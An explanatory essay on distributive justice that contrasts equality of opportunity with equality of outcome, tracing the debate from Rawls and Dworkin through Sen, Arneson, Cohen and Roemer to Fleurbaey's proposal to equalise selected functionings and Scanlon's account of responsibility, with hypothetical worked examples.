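# Equal opportunity or equal social outcomes: Fleurbaey's distinction and theories of fair distribution

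## What separates equal opportunity from equal outcomes?

Equality of opportunity and equality of outcome are two ideals of distributive justice, which concerns how a society should share benefits and burdens. Equalising outcomes means arranging taxes, services and transfers so that everyone ends up with the same amount of something, such as income or health. Equalising opportunity means giving everyone the same chance of getting that thing and accepting that some will end up with more of it. Roemer (2002), in *Equality of opportunity*, thought equal opportunity probably had wider support in advanced societies than any other conception of justice. Its supporters disagree about what it demands, though, and some versions call for a good deal of redistribution.

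Advocates of equal outcomes have to say which outcome they mean, because equality in one respect usually brings inequality in another. People with equal incomes, for example, will almost certainly differ in how much satisfaction they find in their lives, as the legal philosopher Dworkin pointed out in *What Is Equality?* (1981). An essay in Boston Review lists income, life expectancy and welfare among the possible outcomes. Welfare is philosophers' word for how well a life goes for the person living it, which some measure by enjoyment and others by how far people get what they prefer.

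Two hypothetical pupils, Ana and Ben, both score 70 in the same exam. Ana has her own desk, graduate parents and a tutor, and studies five hours a week. Ben shares a bedroom with two brothers, has nobody to ask for help, and studies fifteen hours a week. Ana's home would give her 60 marks without any study, Ben's would give him 40, and each weekly hour of study adds two marks for either of them. The mark is the *outcome*. The home is a *circumstance*, a characteristic nobody holds the pupil responsible for. Hours of study are a *responsibility characteristic*, which people do hold the pupil responsible for, at least provisionally.

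Ana and Ben both score 70 marks, so someone who wants equal marks has nothing to correct. Someone who wants equal opportunity would object, because Ana's home gives her 20 more marks than Ben for the same hours of work, and she would have scored 90 if she had worked as long as he did. If their homes were identical, their marks would differ by 20 because of their hours, and only the person who wants equal marks would object.

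### How much an opportunity has to include

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity* defines *formal* equality of opportunity as holding when desirable positions are open to all applicants and go to the best qualified. The older slogan for this idea, "careers open to talents", was aimed at guild privilege, noble birth and nepotism. Formal equality places no condition on how applicants became qualified. Even a dictatorship could satisfy it, if anyone could apply to be dictator and the fittest applicant got the job. Ana and Ben's exam satisfies it too, provided anyone may sit the exam and the examiners mark it fairly.

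In 1962 the philosopher Bernard Williams showed that opening positions to everyone by law can change little about who gets them. In his example, a hereditary class of warriors rules a society, and reformers then open the class to anyone who passes a test of military prowess. Only the children of the rich pass, because everyone else is too badly nourished to develop the skills, so the same families still rule.

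John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) set the terms of the modern debate, asked for more. Under his *fair equality of opportunity*, people with the same native talent and the same willingness to use it have the same prospects of success, whatever class they come from. Ben would no longer lose 20 marks because of his home. Taken strictly, this principle would require society to match any advantage rich parents buy for their child by giving an equivalent to every other child of the same talent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the worry that this would mean intolerable meddling in family life. The Rawls scholar Samuel Freeman thinks Rawls meant something milder, that everyone should have the chance to develop their talents.

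Even the strict version, fair equality of opportunity, allows unequal results that come from talent. If Ana and Ben had equal homes and equal hours but Ana were quicker at mathematics, she would still end up ahead. Rawls was uneasy about this. As Knight and Stemplowska explain in the *Introduction* to a collection of essays on responsibility and justice, he reasoned that natural gifts come from a lottery just as social class does, and that both are "arbitrary from a moral perspective". He therefore proposed a separate rule, the *difference principle*, which permits economic inequalities only where they benefit the worst-off.

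Later egalitarians broadened the idea of opportunity. They argued that if people are not responsible for their class or talent, society should offset every disadvantage that people did not bring on themselves. Elizabeth Anderson, a critic of this position, named it *luck egalitarianism*. It covers far more than jobs and university places, since people can also be unlucky in their health, their bodies and even their tastes. Applying it requires a measure of disadvantage and a way to tell which disadvantages are a person's own responsibility, and most of the debate since 1979 has been about these two requirements.

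### Equality of what?

The economist and philosopher Sen gave the debate its name in *Equality of What?* (1979). *Equality of Opportunity* (Roemer and Trannoy, 2014) lists Sen, Dworkin, Richard Arneson and G. A. Cohen as the main philosophical contributors after Rawls.

The *expensive tastes* objection challenges the idea that a fair distribution gives everyone equal welfare. The idea is appealing because money and goods matter only for what they do for people's lives, and every later theory in the debate has had to deal with the objection. Dworkin illustrates it with a rich father drawing up his will. One of his children is blind, one is a playboy with expensive tastes, and one is a poet with humble needs. If the father wants his children to have equal welfare, he must leave the blind child a larger share, which seems right. But he must also leave the playboy a larger share, because someone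 who enjoys only champagne needs more money to be as content as a beer drinker, and few people think the playboy has a claim to it.

Rawls gave a similar example, in which one person is content with milk, bread and beans while another is distraught without fine wines and exotic dishes. He proposed comparing people's *primary goods* instead of their welfare. These are the all-purpose means that any rational person wants: rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. In his view, society owes people a fair share of these goods, but they are responsible for what they do with it, because they can form and revise their own aims and because it would be unfair for people of modest tastes to pay for others' lack of self-discipline.

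This answer rejects the claim to champagne, but Sen showed that it also rejects the claim to a wheelchair. Suppose a disabled man gets half as much utility from any given income as a second man, who delights in everything. A utilitarian, who wants the largest total utility, would give the disabled man less money because the other man gets more utility from it. Rawls's difference principle gives him neither more nor less on account of his disability. Equality of welfare gives him more only if his welfare is lower than other people's, so he loses his claim if a sunny temperament or low expectations keep him as happy as they are. Sen concluded that he still has a claim, based on his inability to move about. He thought Rawls's theory suffered from a kind of "fetishism" because it focused on goods and neglected what goods do for people, who differ widely in what they can do with the same goods.

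A satisfactory theory would therefore justify funding the wheelchair but not the champagne, and do so on a single consistent principle. Dworkin proposed *equality of resources*, in which everyone starts with the same amount of currency and bids in an auction for all the society's resources. The result is equal if it passes the *envy test*, meaning that nobody would rather have someone else's bundle. Someone who loves champagne can bid for it, but has to give up other things at prices set by what other people want. After the auction, people invest, consume, work and gamble as they please, and the theory permits the inequalities that result from those decisions.

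Bodies and talents are also resources, but they cannot be auctioned. Arneson (1989), in *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare*, explains why. If each of N people owned a 1/N share of everybody's working time, a gifted surgeon would have to pay a high price to buy back her own hours, while an unskilled neighbour could buy his for very little. Dworkin called this the slavery of the talented. He instead based compensation on the insurance that people would have bought against disability or lack of talent, and funded it by taxing those who escaped these misfortunes. In the wording of the review article *Liberalism, justice, and markets* (2000), a distribution should be "ambition-sensitive" but not "endowment-sensitive".

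Arneson thought Dworkin had conflated two questions. One is whether to compare people's welfare or their resources, and the other is whether to equalise what people have or what they had the opportunity to get. Dworkin had compared equal *welfare* with what was in effect equal *opportunity* for resources. Champagne tastes are a problem only for a theory that equalises what people end up with, because someone who deliberately acquires such a taste had the same chance of a contented life as everyone else. The same is true of someone who loses a voluntary high-stakes bet or gives up comfort to save the whales. Arneson therefore proposed *equal opportunity for welfare*.

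Arneson represents the life choices facing each person at the start of adulthood as a branching tree, and ranks the possible courses through it from most to least prudent. Let W(i, k) be the welfare that person i can expect from the k-th best course. Opportunity is equal when W(i, k) = W(j, k) for every pair of people i and j and every k. People also differ, through no fault of their own, in how well they can see their options and stick to a plan, and society has to make up for that as well. In a 1995 postscript, Arneson gave guardrails at cliff edges and compulsory saving for old age as examples. He also put the idea more simply, saying that everyone who behaved as prudently as one could reasonably expect of them would have the same expected welfare over a lifetime.

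No government could collect the facts needed to apply Arneson's equal opportunity for welfare, and he accepts that income or resources may have to serve as rough proxies. He also accepts that if hard determinism is true, so that prior causes fix every choice and nobody is responsible for anything, then every inequality is unchosen and equal opportunity for welfare amounts to equal welfare. His distinction between opportunity and outcome therefore depends on people having some control over their lives.

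Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, agreed with Arneson about choice but thought welfare too narrow a measure. A man with paralysed legs should get a wheelchair even if he is cheerful and easily made happy. Cohen thought resources were too narrow a measure as well. The same man can move his arms well but suffers severe pain afterwards, which an expensive medicine would prevent. He lacks no capacity, Cohen argued, so only concern for his welfare explains why he should get the medicine. Cohen proposed *equal access to advantage*, where advantage includes both resources and welfare, but admitted that he could not say systematically what counts as an advantage.

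Cohen's example of the painful arms is probably the weakest part of his case against Dworkin, and his argument about tastes is stronger. Knight and Stemplowska think Dworkin's theory could justify paying for the medicine, since sufferers do not identify with their pain and it counts as an obstacle in their lives. Devooght (2004), in *On Responsibility-Sensitive Egalitarian Ethics*, finds the example unconvincing for a similar reason, because Dworkin understands resources so broadly.

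### Who answers for a taste?

Dworkin imagines Louis, who needs ancient claret and plovers' eggs to reach an ordinary level of welfare. Dworkin and Cohen both refuse to subsidise him, but for different reasons. Dworkin would compensate people for their circumstances, which include their physical and mental powers, but not for their tastes and ambitions, which he counts as part of the person. He makes an exception for cravings that people wish they did not have. Cohen refuses because Louis deliberately cultivated his taste. The two disagree about Paul, who loves photography, an expensive hobby, and cannot help hating fishing, a cheap one that Fred loves. Cohen would subsidise Paul's photography. Dworkin cannot, because Paul could afford to fish as readily as Fred does, so the distribution passes the envy test.

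Devooght sets out two views of what people are responsible for. Rawls and Dworkin hold people responsible for their preferences and ambitions, including ones they never chose, while Arneson and Cohen hold them responsible only for what they chose voluntarily. Take a third pupil, Carl, whose home is like Ben's but who studies only three hours a week, because nobody around him ever saw the point of school. He scores 46. On Dworkin's view, Carl's indifference to school is part of who he is, unless he regards it as an affliction, so he is responsible for the 24 marks between him and Ben. On Cohen's view, he is responsible for them only to the extent that he could have cared more than he did. Study hours are therefore a responsibility characteristic for Dworkin and partly a circumstance for Cohen. Carl's age also matters. Stanford University's teaching material on equal opportunity for welfare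 notes that children who would rather play than study do not seem responsible for that choice until they reach a certain stage of development.

Cohen's line is more intuitive in cases like Paul's but much harder to apply, because someone has to decide which choices were genuine. Cohen saw that this might leave political philosophy stuck in the problem of free will, and replied that "that is just tough luck". He added that choices can be more or less genuine. For example, the more a person knew when choosing, the weaker their complaint afterwards.

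Rawls's own position is less clear-cut than this division. He held people responsible for their tastes but doubted that effort deserves reward, because willingness to try depends on "happy family and social circumstances". Cohen found it hard to see why people who are only partly responsible for both should bear the full penalty for expensive tastes but get no reward for effort. Arneson (2007), in *Rawls, Responsibility, and Distributive Justice*, takes the remark about effort to mean that nobody can reliably tell what people owe to their striving from what they owe to luck. On another reading, which Knight and Stemplowska attribute to Samuel Scheffler, Rawls never based responsibility for tastes on control. On this view, citizens are responsible for their aims because that is their part in a fair division of labour with society, which has done its part once it has given them fair shares.

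Sen changed what is to be compared. In his 1979 lecture, he proposed equality of *basic capabilities*, such as being able to move about, meet one's nutritional needs and take part in the life of the community. He later distinguished a *functioning*, something a person actually does or is, from the *capability* to achieve it. In an example Devooght quotes from Sen, cycling is a functioning, distinct from both owning a bicycle and the pleasure of riding one. Arneson objected that capabilities are endless and mostly worthless, such as Arneson's own ability to trek to the South Pole, and that nobody can say which ones count without appealing to people's preferences. Sen had already granted part of this, since he expected the weights given to different capabilities to vary with each society's conventions.

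A functioning is an outcome, and a capability, Sen's own term, is an opportunity. A society that has listed what matters must still decide which of the two to equalise. In 1995, the economist Marc Fleurbaey proposed that society choose a few functionings and equalise people's achievement of them.

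## What are the strongest arguments for equalising outcomes rather than opportunities?

Some outcomes are easy to defend as targets, and Stanford's *Equality of Outcome* gives the example of literacy among young children. Giving children a chance to learn to read is not enough, because some might miss it, and what matters is that they learn to read. Equal scores in a standardised test seem a much less attractive goal. Defenders of equal outcomes have to show that adults' incomes, jobs and well-being are more like reading than like test scores.

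### Parents' outcomes and children's opportunities

Suppose Ana and Ben, the two pupils in the exam example, had grown up in equally good homes, each adding 60 marks, and Ana got 70 marks and Ben 90 only because he studied longer. If pay depends on marks, Ben will earn more. His daughter will then have the desk and the tutor, and Ana's son will not. Neither child did anything to cause this difference, so the contest between them will be unfair even though their parents' contest was fair.

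The economist John Quiggin argued in a 2004 blog post, *Trapped ?*, that where outcomes are very unequal, meaningful equality of opportunity would take extensive government intervention to keep inequality from passing down the generations. One way to intervene is to limit what parents do for their children, but this soon becomes oppressive. The legal scholar Fishkin (2025) points out that law can restrain the advantages parents give, but eliminating them would require everyone to bring up children in much the same way, which he thinks nobody would want even in an ideal society. The other way is to keep parents' incomes closer together, which leaves parents free to help with homework.

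The philosopher Gina Schouten accepts this but still defends equal opportunity. In a 2023 Boston Review forum, she argues that equal opportunity requires a great deal of equality in outcomes, because advantaged parents will always find ways to give their children a head start. For her, more equal outcomes are only a means, and the injustice is still the unequal opportunity. Her reply seems right, since this argument would give nobody a reason to object to Ben's higher pay if he and Ana had no children. The argument also depends on how strongly advantage passes from parent to child, so a country with excellent schools and a heavy inheritance tax could tolerate wider gaps in outcomes.

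The economist Ravi Kanbur makes a broader version of this argument in *Use with Extreme Caution* (2023), his contribution to the same forum. He observes that one person's choice often becomes another person's circumstance, between teachers and pupils or executives and workers as well as between parents and children. When high earners bid up property prices, for example, rents rise and poorer tenants have to leave, which matters even if they have no children. On this view, any large inequality might damage somebody's opportunities, although Kanbur does not estimate the size of these effects. A supporter of equal opportunity could also address the rent example through housing policy, without changing incomes.

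### Gaps between groups

The political theorist Anne Phillips treats unequal outcomes between groups as evidence of unequal opportunities. In *Sexual Equality & Socialism*, a 1997 essay in the magazine Dissent, she assumes that talents and inclinations are spread roughly equally between the sexes. If opportunities were equal too, men and women would appear in similar proportions in every kind of work and at every level of pay. They do not, so their opportunities cannot have been equal. For sex and race, she concludes, there is "no significant space between equality of opportunities and equality of outcomes". *Defending equality of outcome* (Phillips, 2004) extends the argument to political representation.

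Phillips uses an example from the political philosopher David Miller to answer the objection that men and women choose differently. Most people think it fair that John earns more than Bill if John chose to work longer hours, but they are less sure that he should earn more than Belinda, who chose part-time work to look after her children. Phillips accepts that people can still choose freely when some options are closed to them. She cannot be an opera singer because she lacks the voice, but she chooses freely among her other options. She objects to restrictions that apply to people across the board because they are female or black. Her remedy for the pay gap is to divide care work equally between women and men, which would need parental leave for both and shorter working hours for men.

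The assumption about inclinations is the weak point, because two groups that wanted different things could end up in different jobs with the same opportunities. Phillips would say that the different wants are part of the problem, since girls and boys grow up with different expectations of how they will combine work and family. That answer works on Cohen's view of responsibility but not on Dworkin's. A gap between groups is therefore strong evidence of unequal opportunity, but someone still has to find its cause. In *Equality of Results Revisited*, the historian Leah Gordon adds a political reason to look for the cause. From American debates of the 1960s and 1970s, she warns that people who point to unequal results without explaining them seem to suggest that culture or biology is to blame.

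Even if the inference succeeds, it supports less than the phrase "equal outcomes" suggests. A society in which women made up half of the richest and half of the poorest would pass Phillips's test, however far apart rich and poor were. She allows that an egalitarian society might be able to live with some people earning four times as much as others, provided that sex and race did not determine who was at the bottom. Supporters of equal opportunity can agree. The economist John Roemer proposes grouping people with similar circumstances into types. In *How to equalize opportunities*, Roemer (2009) says policy should make the distribution of results as equal as possible across types while leaving inequality within each type. If sex and race are among the circumstances, equal opportunity already requires the parity that Phillips wants.

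Phillips (2000), in *Equality, pluralism, universality*, also argues that sorting each person's position into luck and choice hides how one person's gain depends on another's loss, an objection that parity between groups would not answer. A household with two high earners is comfortable partly because its cleaners and nannies earn low wages. Examining the earners' talents and effort would not reveal this. Another political theorist, Iris Young, thought that a broad enough idea of equal opportunity could cover such relationships. Armstrong (2006), in *Debating Opportunities, Outcomes and Democracy*, sides with Phillips over Young, concluding that equal opportunity cannot be the overarching principle of egalitarian politics.

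### How well lives go

The philosopher Christine Sypnowich makes the most direct case for equalising outcomes. In *What's Wrong with Equality of Opportunity* (2020), she argued that egalitarians should make people equal in actual well-being, which she calls flourishing. Her essay *Is Equal Opportunity Enough?* opened a 2023 forum in Boston Review. She objects that equal opportunity allows enormous differences in income, health and education to count as just, so long as they come from people's choices. She doubts that egalitarians believe this when it matters. During the Covid-19 pandemic, some people suggested refusing treatment to patients who had turned down vaccination and other precautions, but none of the forum's contributors would deny anyone essential care. In her closing reply, Sypnowich asks what purpose the ideas of choice and responsibility then serve.

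Kanbur supports her with a point about measurement. The United Nations' Human Development Index draws on Sen's idea of capability, but it measures income, years of schooling and life expectancy, which are mostly things people have achieved. He doubts the available data would allow anything else. He also thinks schooling and long life are valuable in themselves, not only as opportunities for something further.

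Roemer answered that equal opportunity, properly understood, is "neither left- nor right-wing", because how much it redistributes depends on the goals a society sets. Sypnowich reports him as saying that choice matters very little where people's social conditions consist mostly of circumstances, and that children's inequalities are entirely a matter of circumstance. In an earlier essay, published in Boston Review in 1995, Roemer imagines a society that wants equal opportunity for income and lists the influences on a person's education that are beyond their control. These might include the parents' schooling and income, ethnic group, natural intelligence, the number of siblings and whether one parent or two raised the child. Policy then has to offset the effect of everything on the list, so the longer the list, the closer equal opportunity comes to equal outcomes. Roemer expected Sweden to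 draw up a longer list than the United States, but thought his proposal would probably require considerably more equality of income and wealth than the United States then had.

Schouten reaches a similar position by separating what to measure from how far people are responsible for their results, two questions that Sypnowich conflates. A supporter of equal opportunity can also choose to measure flourishing. Schouten thinks that people are rarely responsible for their results, and that "vanishingly few" inequalities are therefore fair. Sypnowich replies that if equal opportunity were so radical, cautious political realists would not like it so much. This is not very convincing, because people can agree on a principle and disagree about the facts that make it radical. Schouten sees this as a reason to keep the principle, since a reformer who shows voters the facts can win them over without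 first converting them to socialism.

That leaves the cases in which people really are responsible. The philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis, also in Boston Review, imagines that the painter Raphael has a twin with the same gifts and the same freedom to develop them, who chooses not to. The twin flourishes less, and Vrousalis sees no injustice in it. Schouten asks whether society should pay for one person's fourth attempt at a fulfilling life before another person's first, especially if the person on the fourth attempt grew up with more privilege. A defender of equal outcomes has trouble explaining why it shouldn't, since that person might be doing just as badly. Sypnowich's argument is most persuasive for urgent needs such as medical care, where almost nobody wants treatment to depend on how the patient fell ill, and much weaker when people choose not to develop their talents or want support for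 repeated attempts at a fulfilling life.

### The option nobody would take

The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen attacked Arneson's version of equal opportunity, which lists each person's possible courses of life in order of expected welfare and requires everyone's lists to have the same welfare at every rank. Suppose Dora's and Emil's lists match except at the tenth place, where Dora's course would bring her 20 units of welfare and Emil's would bring him 30. Neither would ever take their tenth-best course, and both follow their best one and end up with 80 units.

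Dora and Emil have unequal opportunities by Arneson's definition, because W(Dora, 10) ≠ W(Emil, 10), but someone who cares about equal outcomes would find nothing to correct. Dora has no obvious complaint, and equalising their opportunities would mean spending money to improve a course of life she will never follow. The example suggests, as defenders of equal outcomes have long argued, that opportunities matter because of what people get from them.

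Arneson could have replied that opportunity concerns what people could do, and that Dora *could* have taken the tenth option even though she would not have. But this fits badly with his reason for caring about opportunities, which was their effect on welfare. In his 1999 reply to Lippert-Rasmussen, he gave up equal opportunity for welfare as an ideal because he had come to think that equality of any kind was not what fundamentally mattered. He now held that helping someone matters more the worse off they are, and more again the less responsible they are for being badly off. This view takes account of both results and responsibility without requiring people's options to match.

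Arneson's change of mind therefore gives only limited support to equal outcomes, and Lippert-Rasmussen did not become an outcome egalitarian either. In his later theory, as *Unequally Egalitarian* describes it, people should be equal in what they reasonably care about for its own sake, and inequalities in this are unjust unless people are responsible for them. Voorhoeve, in *Equal Opportunity, Equality, and Responsibility*, defends a version of equal opportunity for welfare as the best way to combine equality, responsibility and respect for people's different ideas of a good life.

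The objection may also not apply to theories that equalise people's sets of options before anyone chooses. According to Roemer's 2002 article, the earliest formal work on equal opportunity in social choice theory (the mathematical study of collective decisions) took it to mean giving everyone the same set of choices. If society owes people the set itself, it owes them even the options they never use. A law that barred Dora alone from becoming a pilot would wrong her even if she had never wanted to fly. Society also has to set out the options before it knows who will take which, so it cannot leave out the ones that will turn out to be irrelevant.

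Dworkin's envy test avoids the problem in another way. If we apply it to sets of options, Dora has no reason to want Emil's set, because she would pick the same best course from either. The two sets therefore count as equal. Anyone who values unused options for their own sake has a harder task, because they have to say how much each one counts. Being barred from a profession seems serious in a way that having a slightly worse tenth-best life does not.

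### What equal outcomes would cost

In his 1995 essay, Roemer tells a story much like Dworkin's about the father's will, except that the dying parent has already given the three children equal opportunities. Alicia wants to teach music. Bob, a poor athlete, wants to climb Everest, and Karl, who is no more musical than Alicia, wants to be a concert violinist. To make their lives equally successful by their own standards, the parent must leave most of the estate to Bob and Karl, since Bob needs sherpas and Karl needs an eighteenth-century violin. Roemer thinks that people who are free to choose their lives must be held responsible for those choices, or else the freedom is empty. Gambling is the clearest example, because nobody could really place a bet if society reversed every win and loss.

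A related complaint is that people who work harder would subsidise those who work less. Suppose each mark Ana and Ben score adds £1,000 a year to their later pay. If they came from equally good homes, Ana would earn £70,000 and Ben £90,000. Equalising their incomes would give each of them £80,000, even though Ben studied ten more hours a week than Ana. If the arrangement covered a million people, Ben's extra £20,000 would raise everyone's income, including his own, by two pence. Ana could stop studying altogether, and her own income would fall by a penny.

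The incentive objection follows from the same arithmetic. If every pupil stopped studying because it no longer raised their income, all of them would score 60 and each would receive £60,000, which is less than Ana earned without any equalisation. This is a worst case, since people also study out of interest or pride, but fully equalising incomes does remove the financial reward for effort.

Roemer's redistribution would also weaken incentives, and he gives two answers to this objection. He favours the policy that equalises opportunities at the highest achievable level, which rules out making everyone equally poor. He adds that someone who wants to maximise average income has chosen a different goal from equal opportunity. A defender of equal outcomes can use both answers, but they help less. Equal opportunity lets Ben keep what he earns by working longer than others from similar homes, so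 he still has a reason to study. Strict income equality would not let him keep this extra income, because any reward for extra hours would make incomes unequal again.

These objections are much weaker when society equalises only a few things, such as the basic achievements that Fleurbaey calls selected functionings. If paying for them took a fifth of everyone's income, Ben would keep £1,600 of the £2,000 that each weekly hour of study brings him. He would still have a financial reason to work, and society would not provide Bob's sherpas. Stanford records a worry that equal outcomes could make people's characters and preferences uniform, but this too is mainly a problem when society equalises everything. The sadist is a problem only if society equalises welfare, rather than guaranteeing things like health care or shelter. Devooght recalls Rawls's objection that equal welfare gives weight to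 people's desires even when part of their happiness lies in other people's suffering.

Other objections still apply. Careful people still pay when a guaranteed service treats an illness that the patient could have avoided, although the bill is smaller, and some philosophers think refusing treatment would be too harsh. The freedom objection returns if society promises an *achievement* such as good health, because it can offer treatment but cannot make people healthy without interfering in how they live. Scarce positions are a problem even on a short list. If ten children want each place at a school, they can all get the same result only if the places are wasted, and Stanford suggests a lottery, which equalises their chances. A society can avoid this problem by leaving such positions off its list.

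Choosing which outcomes to equalise is difficult, and probably a worse problem for equality in a few outcomes than for equal welfare, which can leave each person to judge what makes their life go well. Phillips, like Sypnowich, dislikes excusing inequality by pointing to choice, but in *Beyond Choice* (2023) she asks who would decide which pursuits are valuable in societies that readily dismiss the views of people with less education or status. The philosopher Zofia Stemplowska argues in Boston Review that money spent on fertility treatment is not available for music or for buses to remote villages, and that if the matter goes to a vote, the majority may fund its own way of flourishing. She would therefore leave people room to decide for themselves, within fair shares of resources.

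Stemplowska thinks a society can leave room for choice and still guarantee some goods to everyone. She names Fleurbaey and herself among several writers who have argued that the idea of equal opportunity does not determine how much weight choice must have. A society could decide that choice never justifies going without essential medical treatment, decent housing or a basic income, but that it can justify inequalities in other things.

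## What did Fleurbaey mean by an equal social outcome?

Fleurbaey (1995), in *Equal Opportunity or Equal Social Outcome?*, proposed that a society choose a few outcomes, make people equal in those, and leave the rest of life to individuals. "Social" outcomes are the ones society takes responsibility for, which include health and housing but not how satisfied people are.

By 1995 most people in the debate agreed that "egalitarianism must be selective", as Fleurbaey put it, because Rawls and Dworkin had persuaded them that a just society does not equalise welfare as a whole. They still disagreed about how to choose what to equalise. Most of them wanted to determine first what people are responsible for, and then equalise everything else. Fleurbaey instead wanted society to decide first which outcomes matter enough to equalise, and then leave people responsible for the rest.

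### Two places to draw the line

Fleurbaey described the existing theories as competing views of where to draw the line between "talent" and "will", his words for circumstances and responsibility characteristics. He put Rawls and Dworkin in an "equal resources" school, and Arneson, Cohen, Roemer and Sen in an "equal opportunity" school. The first school counts a taste that someone could not help having as will, while the second counts it as talent.

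Sen fits this grouping badly, because his case for capabilities did not depend on a test of what each person had chosen. Arneson, Cohen and Roemer do need such a test, and so does Dworkin, though to a lesser extent. As Devooght explains, Dworkin would compensate someone who gets lung cancer after living normally but not someone who gets it after a lifetime of heavy smoking, because the smoker chose the risk.

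### The trouble with control

*Responsibility by control* means holding people responsible only for what they freely chose or could have controlled, as Arneson and Cohen do. A government that adopts it has to know which choices were free, the difficulty that Cohen called tough luck. Philosophers have not settled whether any choices are free, but governments still have to set taxes and hospital budgets. Fleurbaey's reference list includes Peter van Inwagen's *An Essay on Free Will*, which defends free will, and Richard Double's *The Non-Reality of Free Will*.

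Devooght asks whether laziness is different from lameness. A person may be born with either, and bad treatment in childhood can cause either. If we trace every trait back to heredity and upbringing, the person is responsible for nothing.

Physics may be partly random, but chance does not give people any more control over their intentions. In *The Significance of Choice*, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon (1986) replaced determinism with a weaker claim, the *Causal Thesis*, which holds that causal laws link human decisions to earlier events just as they link other events in nature, either with certainty or with some probability. If somebody's intentions had been produced a few minutes ago by electrical stimulation of the brain, we would not blame that person for acting on them. On the Causal Thesis, outside forces produced everyone's intentions, only more slowly and by other means.

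A defender of responsibility by control could answer that courts decide every day whether people acted freely, and do it without metaphysics. They look for duress, insanity and the like, and treat everyone else as responsible. Scanlon thinks this answer is partly right but begs the question in its simple form, because common sense also excuses people when outside causes produced their behaviour. The defender still has to explain why hypnosis excuses people and an ordinary upbringing does not. Schouten defends equal opportunity in Boston Review, but grants that asking which shortfalls people are responsible for leads straight to questions about free will and determinism.

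Even if philosophers solved the problem, officials would still have to judge individual cases. In *What Is the Point of Equality?*, Anderson (1999) describes a man with lung cancer who started smoking as a soldier. To decide whether the state should pay for his treatment, officials would have to judge whether he ought to have resisted more firmly, given the pressure from other soldiers, the advertising, the relief that cigarettes gave him in combat, and his chances to give up after the war. Anderson finds such judgments intrusive and disrespectful. She adds that under such a system people would learn to present themselves as helpless, because they could get money by telling a good story of undeserved misfortune. This objection seems to me stronger than the metaphysical one, since it would apply even if everybody had free will.

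Devooght also argues that nature is morally neutral, so a natural fact about who had control cannot settle a moral question, just as having teeth does not mean we ought to eat meat. This argument is less convincing, because Cohen starts from the moral premise that people should not suffer for what they could not help, and uses the facts only to apply it.

A rule based on control also gives odd results when the choice was a good one. In another of Devooght's examples, someone damages their own health by saving a child. The rescuer knew the danger and acted freely, so under a strict version of the rule they would have to pay for their own treatment. Almost nobody would accept this, which suggests that people's views about who should pay depend on more than who had control.

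### Delegating responsibility

Fleurbaey's alternative is *responsibility by delegation*. In a 1998 survey that Devooght quotes, Fleurbaey says that society delegates responsibility for some matter to a person when it decides not to spend resources on how it turns out for them. This doesn't depend on how much control the person has over the matter. Public policy may still affect it. For example, a new motorway changes how much people enjoy their gardens, but their enjoyment is "not a part of any direct social objective".

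Parents do something similar when they give a teenager a clothing allowance but keep paying for food and the dentist. The teenager has to manage on the allowance even if they cannot help liking expensive shoes, but the parents will pay for a filling even if the teenager never brushed their teeth.

The matters for which society takes responsibility are the *selected functionings*, a term that builds on Sen's. Devooght reports that Fleurbaey's examples were health care, shelter and social integration, and that Fleurbaey left the selection to society. If S is the set of selected functionings and x(i, k) is how well person i does in functioning k, the aim is that x(i, k) = x(j, k) for every pair of people i and j and every k in S. Society has no target for anything outside S. Equal opportunity, by contrast, requires the same result only for people with the same responsibility characteristics,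 so applying it requires first knowing what those characteristics are.

Farah, Gus and Hana are three hypothetical claimants. A storm brings a roof down on Farah and breaks her leg. Gus breaks his by climbing a ladder he knew was faulty. Hana is healthy but discontented, because she has cultivated a taste for opera festivals abroad. Surgery would cost £8,000 for each leg, and £8,000 worth of festivals would make Hana as content as other people.

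| Claimant | Equal opportunity, judged by control | Equal social outcome | Equal welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farah (storm) | Society pays | Society pays | Society pays |
| Gus (carelessness) | Gus pays | Society pays | Society pays |
| Hana (costly taste) | Hana pays | Hana pays | Society pays |
| Public cost | £8,000 | £16,000 | £24,000 |

Fleurbaey's proposal falls between the other two in this example, but it is not always more generous than equal opportunity. If Hana had never cultivated her taste and could not get rid of it, Cohen would subsidise her, as he would subsidise Paul's photography. Fleurbaey would not, because satisfaction is not on the list, and how she acquired her taste does not matter to him. Delegation gives more help than responsibility by control to people who are careless with their health, but less to people who are unlucky in their tastes.

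Like Sen's disabled man, Farah would lose her claim under equal welfare if she stayed cheerful, but she would keep it under Fleurbaey's proposal because the claim would depend on her health.

### Scanlon on doing enough for people

Devooght calls both Fleurbaey's and Scanlon's views "responsibility by delegation". Both philosophers separate responsibility from free will, but Scanlon does it by asking why people want choices.

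Choices are often useful; diners who order for themselves, for example, are more likely to get a meal they like. People also care about making some choices themselves, such as whom to live with, whatever the result. In his 2019 lecture handout *Health Care and Responsibility*, Scanlon lists three kinds of reason for valuing a choice: instrumental, expressive and symbolic. None of these reasons requires the choice to be free of outside causes. A diner's preference for fish over liver has such causes, but ordering is still the best way for the diner to get fish.

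Scanlon applies this to pay. Suppose a society without large economic inequalities needs some workers to do overtime, and offers a bonus that attracts enough volunteers. Who volunteers will depend partly on unchosen facts about people's upbringing. The resulting inequality still seems fair, because everyone had a worthwhile choice under good conditions. Someone who grew up in poverty, however, may lose the will to try and stay poor. Both that failure to try and the overtime workers' decision to volunteer have causes, but offering such a choice to someone who grew up in poverty "is not doing enough for that person".

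In his other main example, a town has to dig up hazardous waste and move it. Officials put up fences and signs, send letters, broadcast warnings and tell people to stay indoors. Some people still breathe in the chemicals, which damage their lungs. One man never hears the warnings and goes for his usual walk. A woman hears them, gets curious and climbs the fence. Another man hears them but forgets, and is exercising in his yard when the trucks go by.

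Scanlon rejects the common view that the woman has no complaint because she knowingly took the risk, which he calls the *Forfeiture View*. He thinks the man who forgot is responsible for his injury too, even though he made no such decision, because the town had warned him and given him a good chance to avoid it. But the town did not succeed in giving the walker that choice, though it may have spent as much on warnings as anyone could ask. On Scanlon's account, the woman's decision matters mainly as evidence of what the town had already done for her.

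One defence of the Forfeiture View is that the woman could not reasonably object to a rule that leaves her to bear the harm, because she could have avoided it without giving anything up. Scanlon answers that people choosing a general rule know that they sometimes choose badly, even when they can see that they are doing so, and that they can reasonably want some protection from their own mistakes. For example, a warning sign beside an open pit may not be enough if a fence would be cheap.

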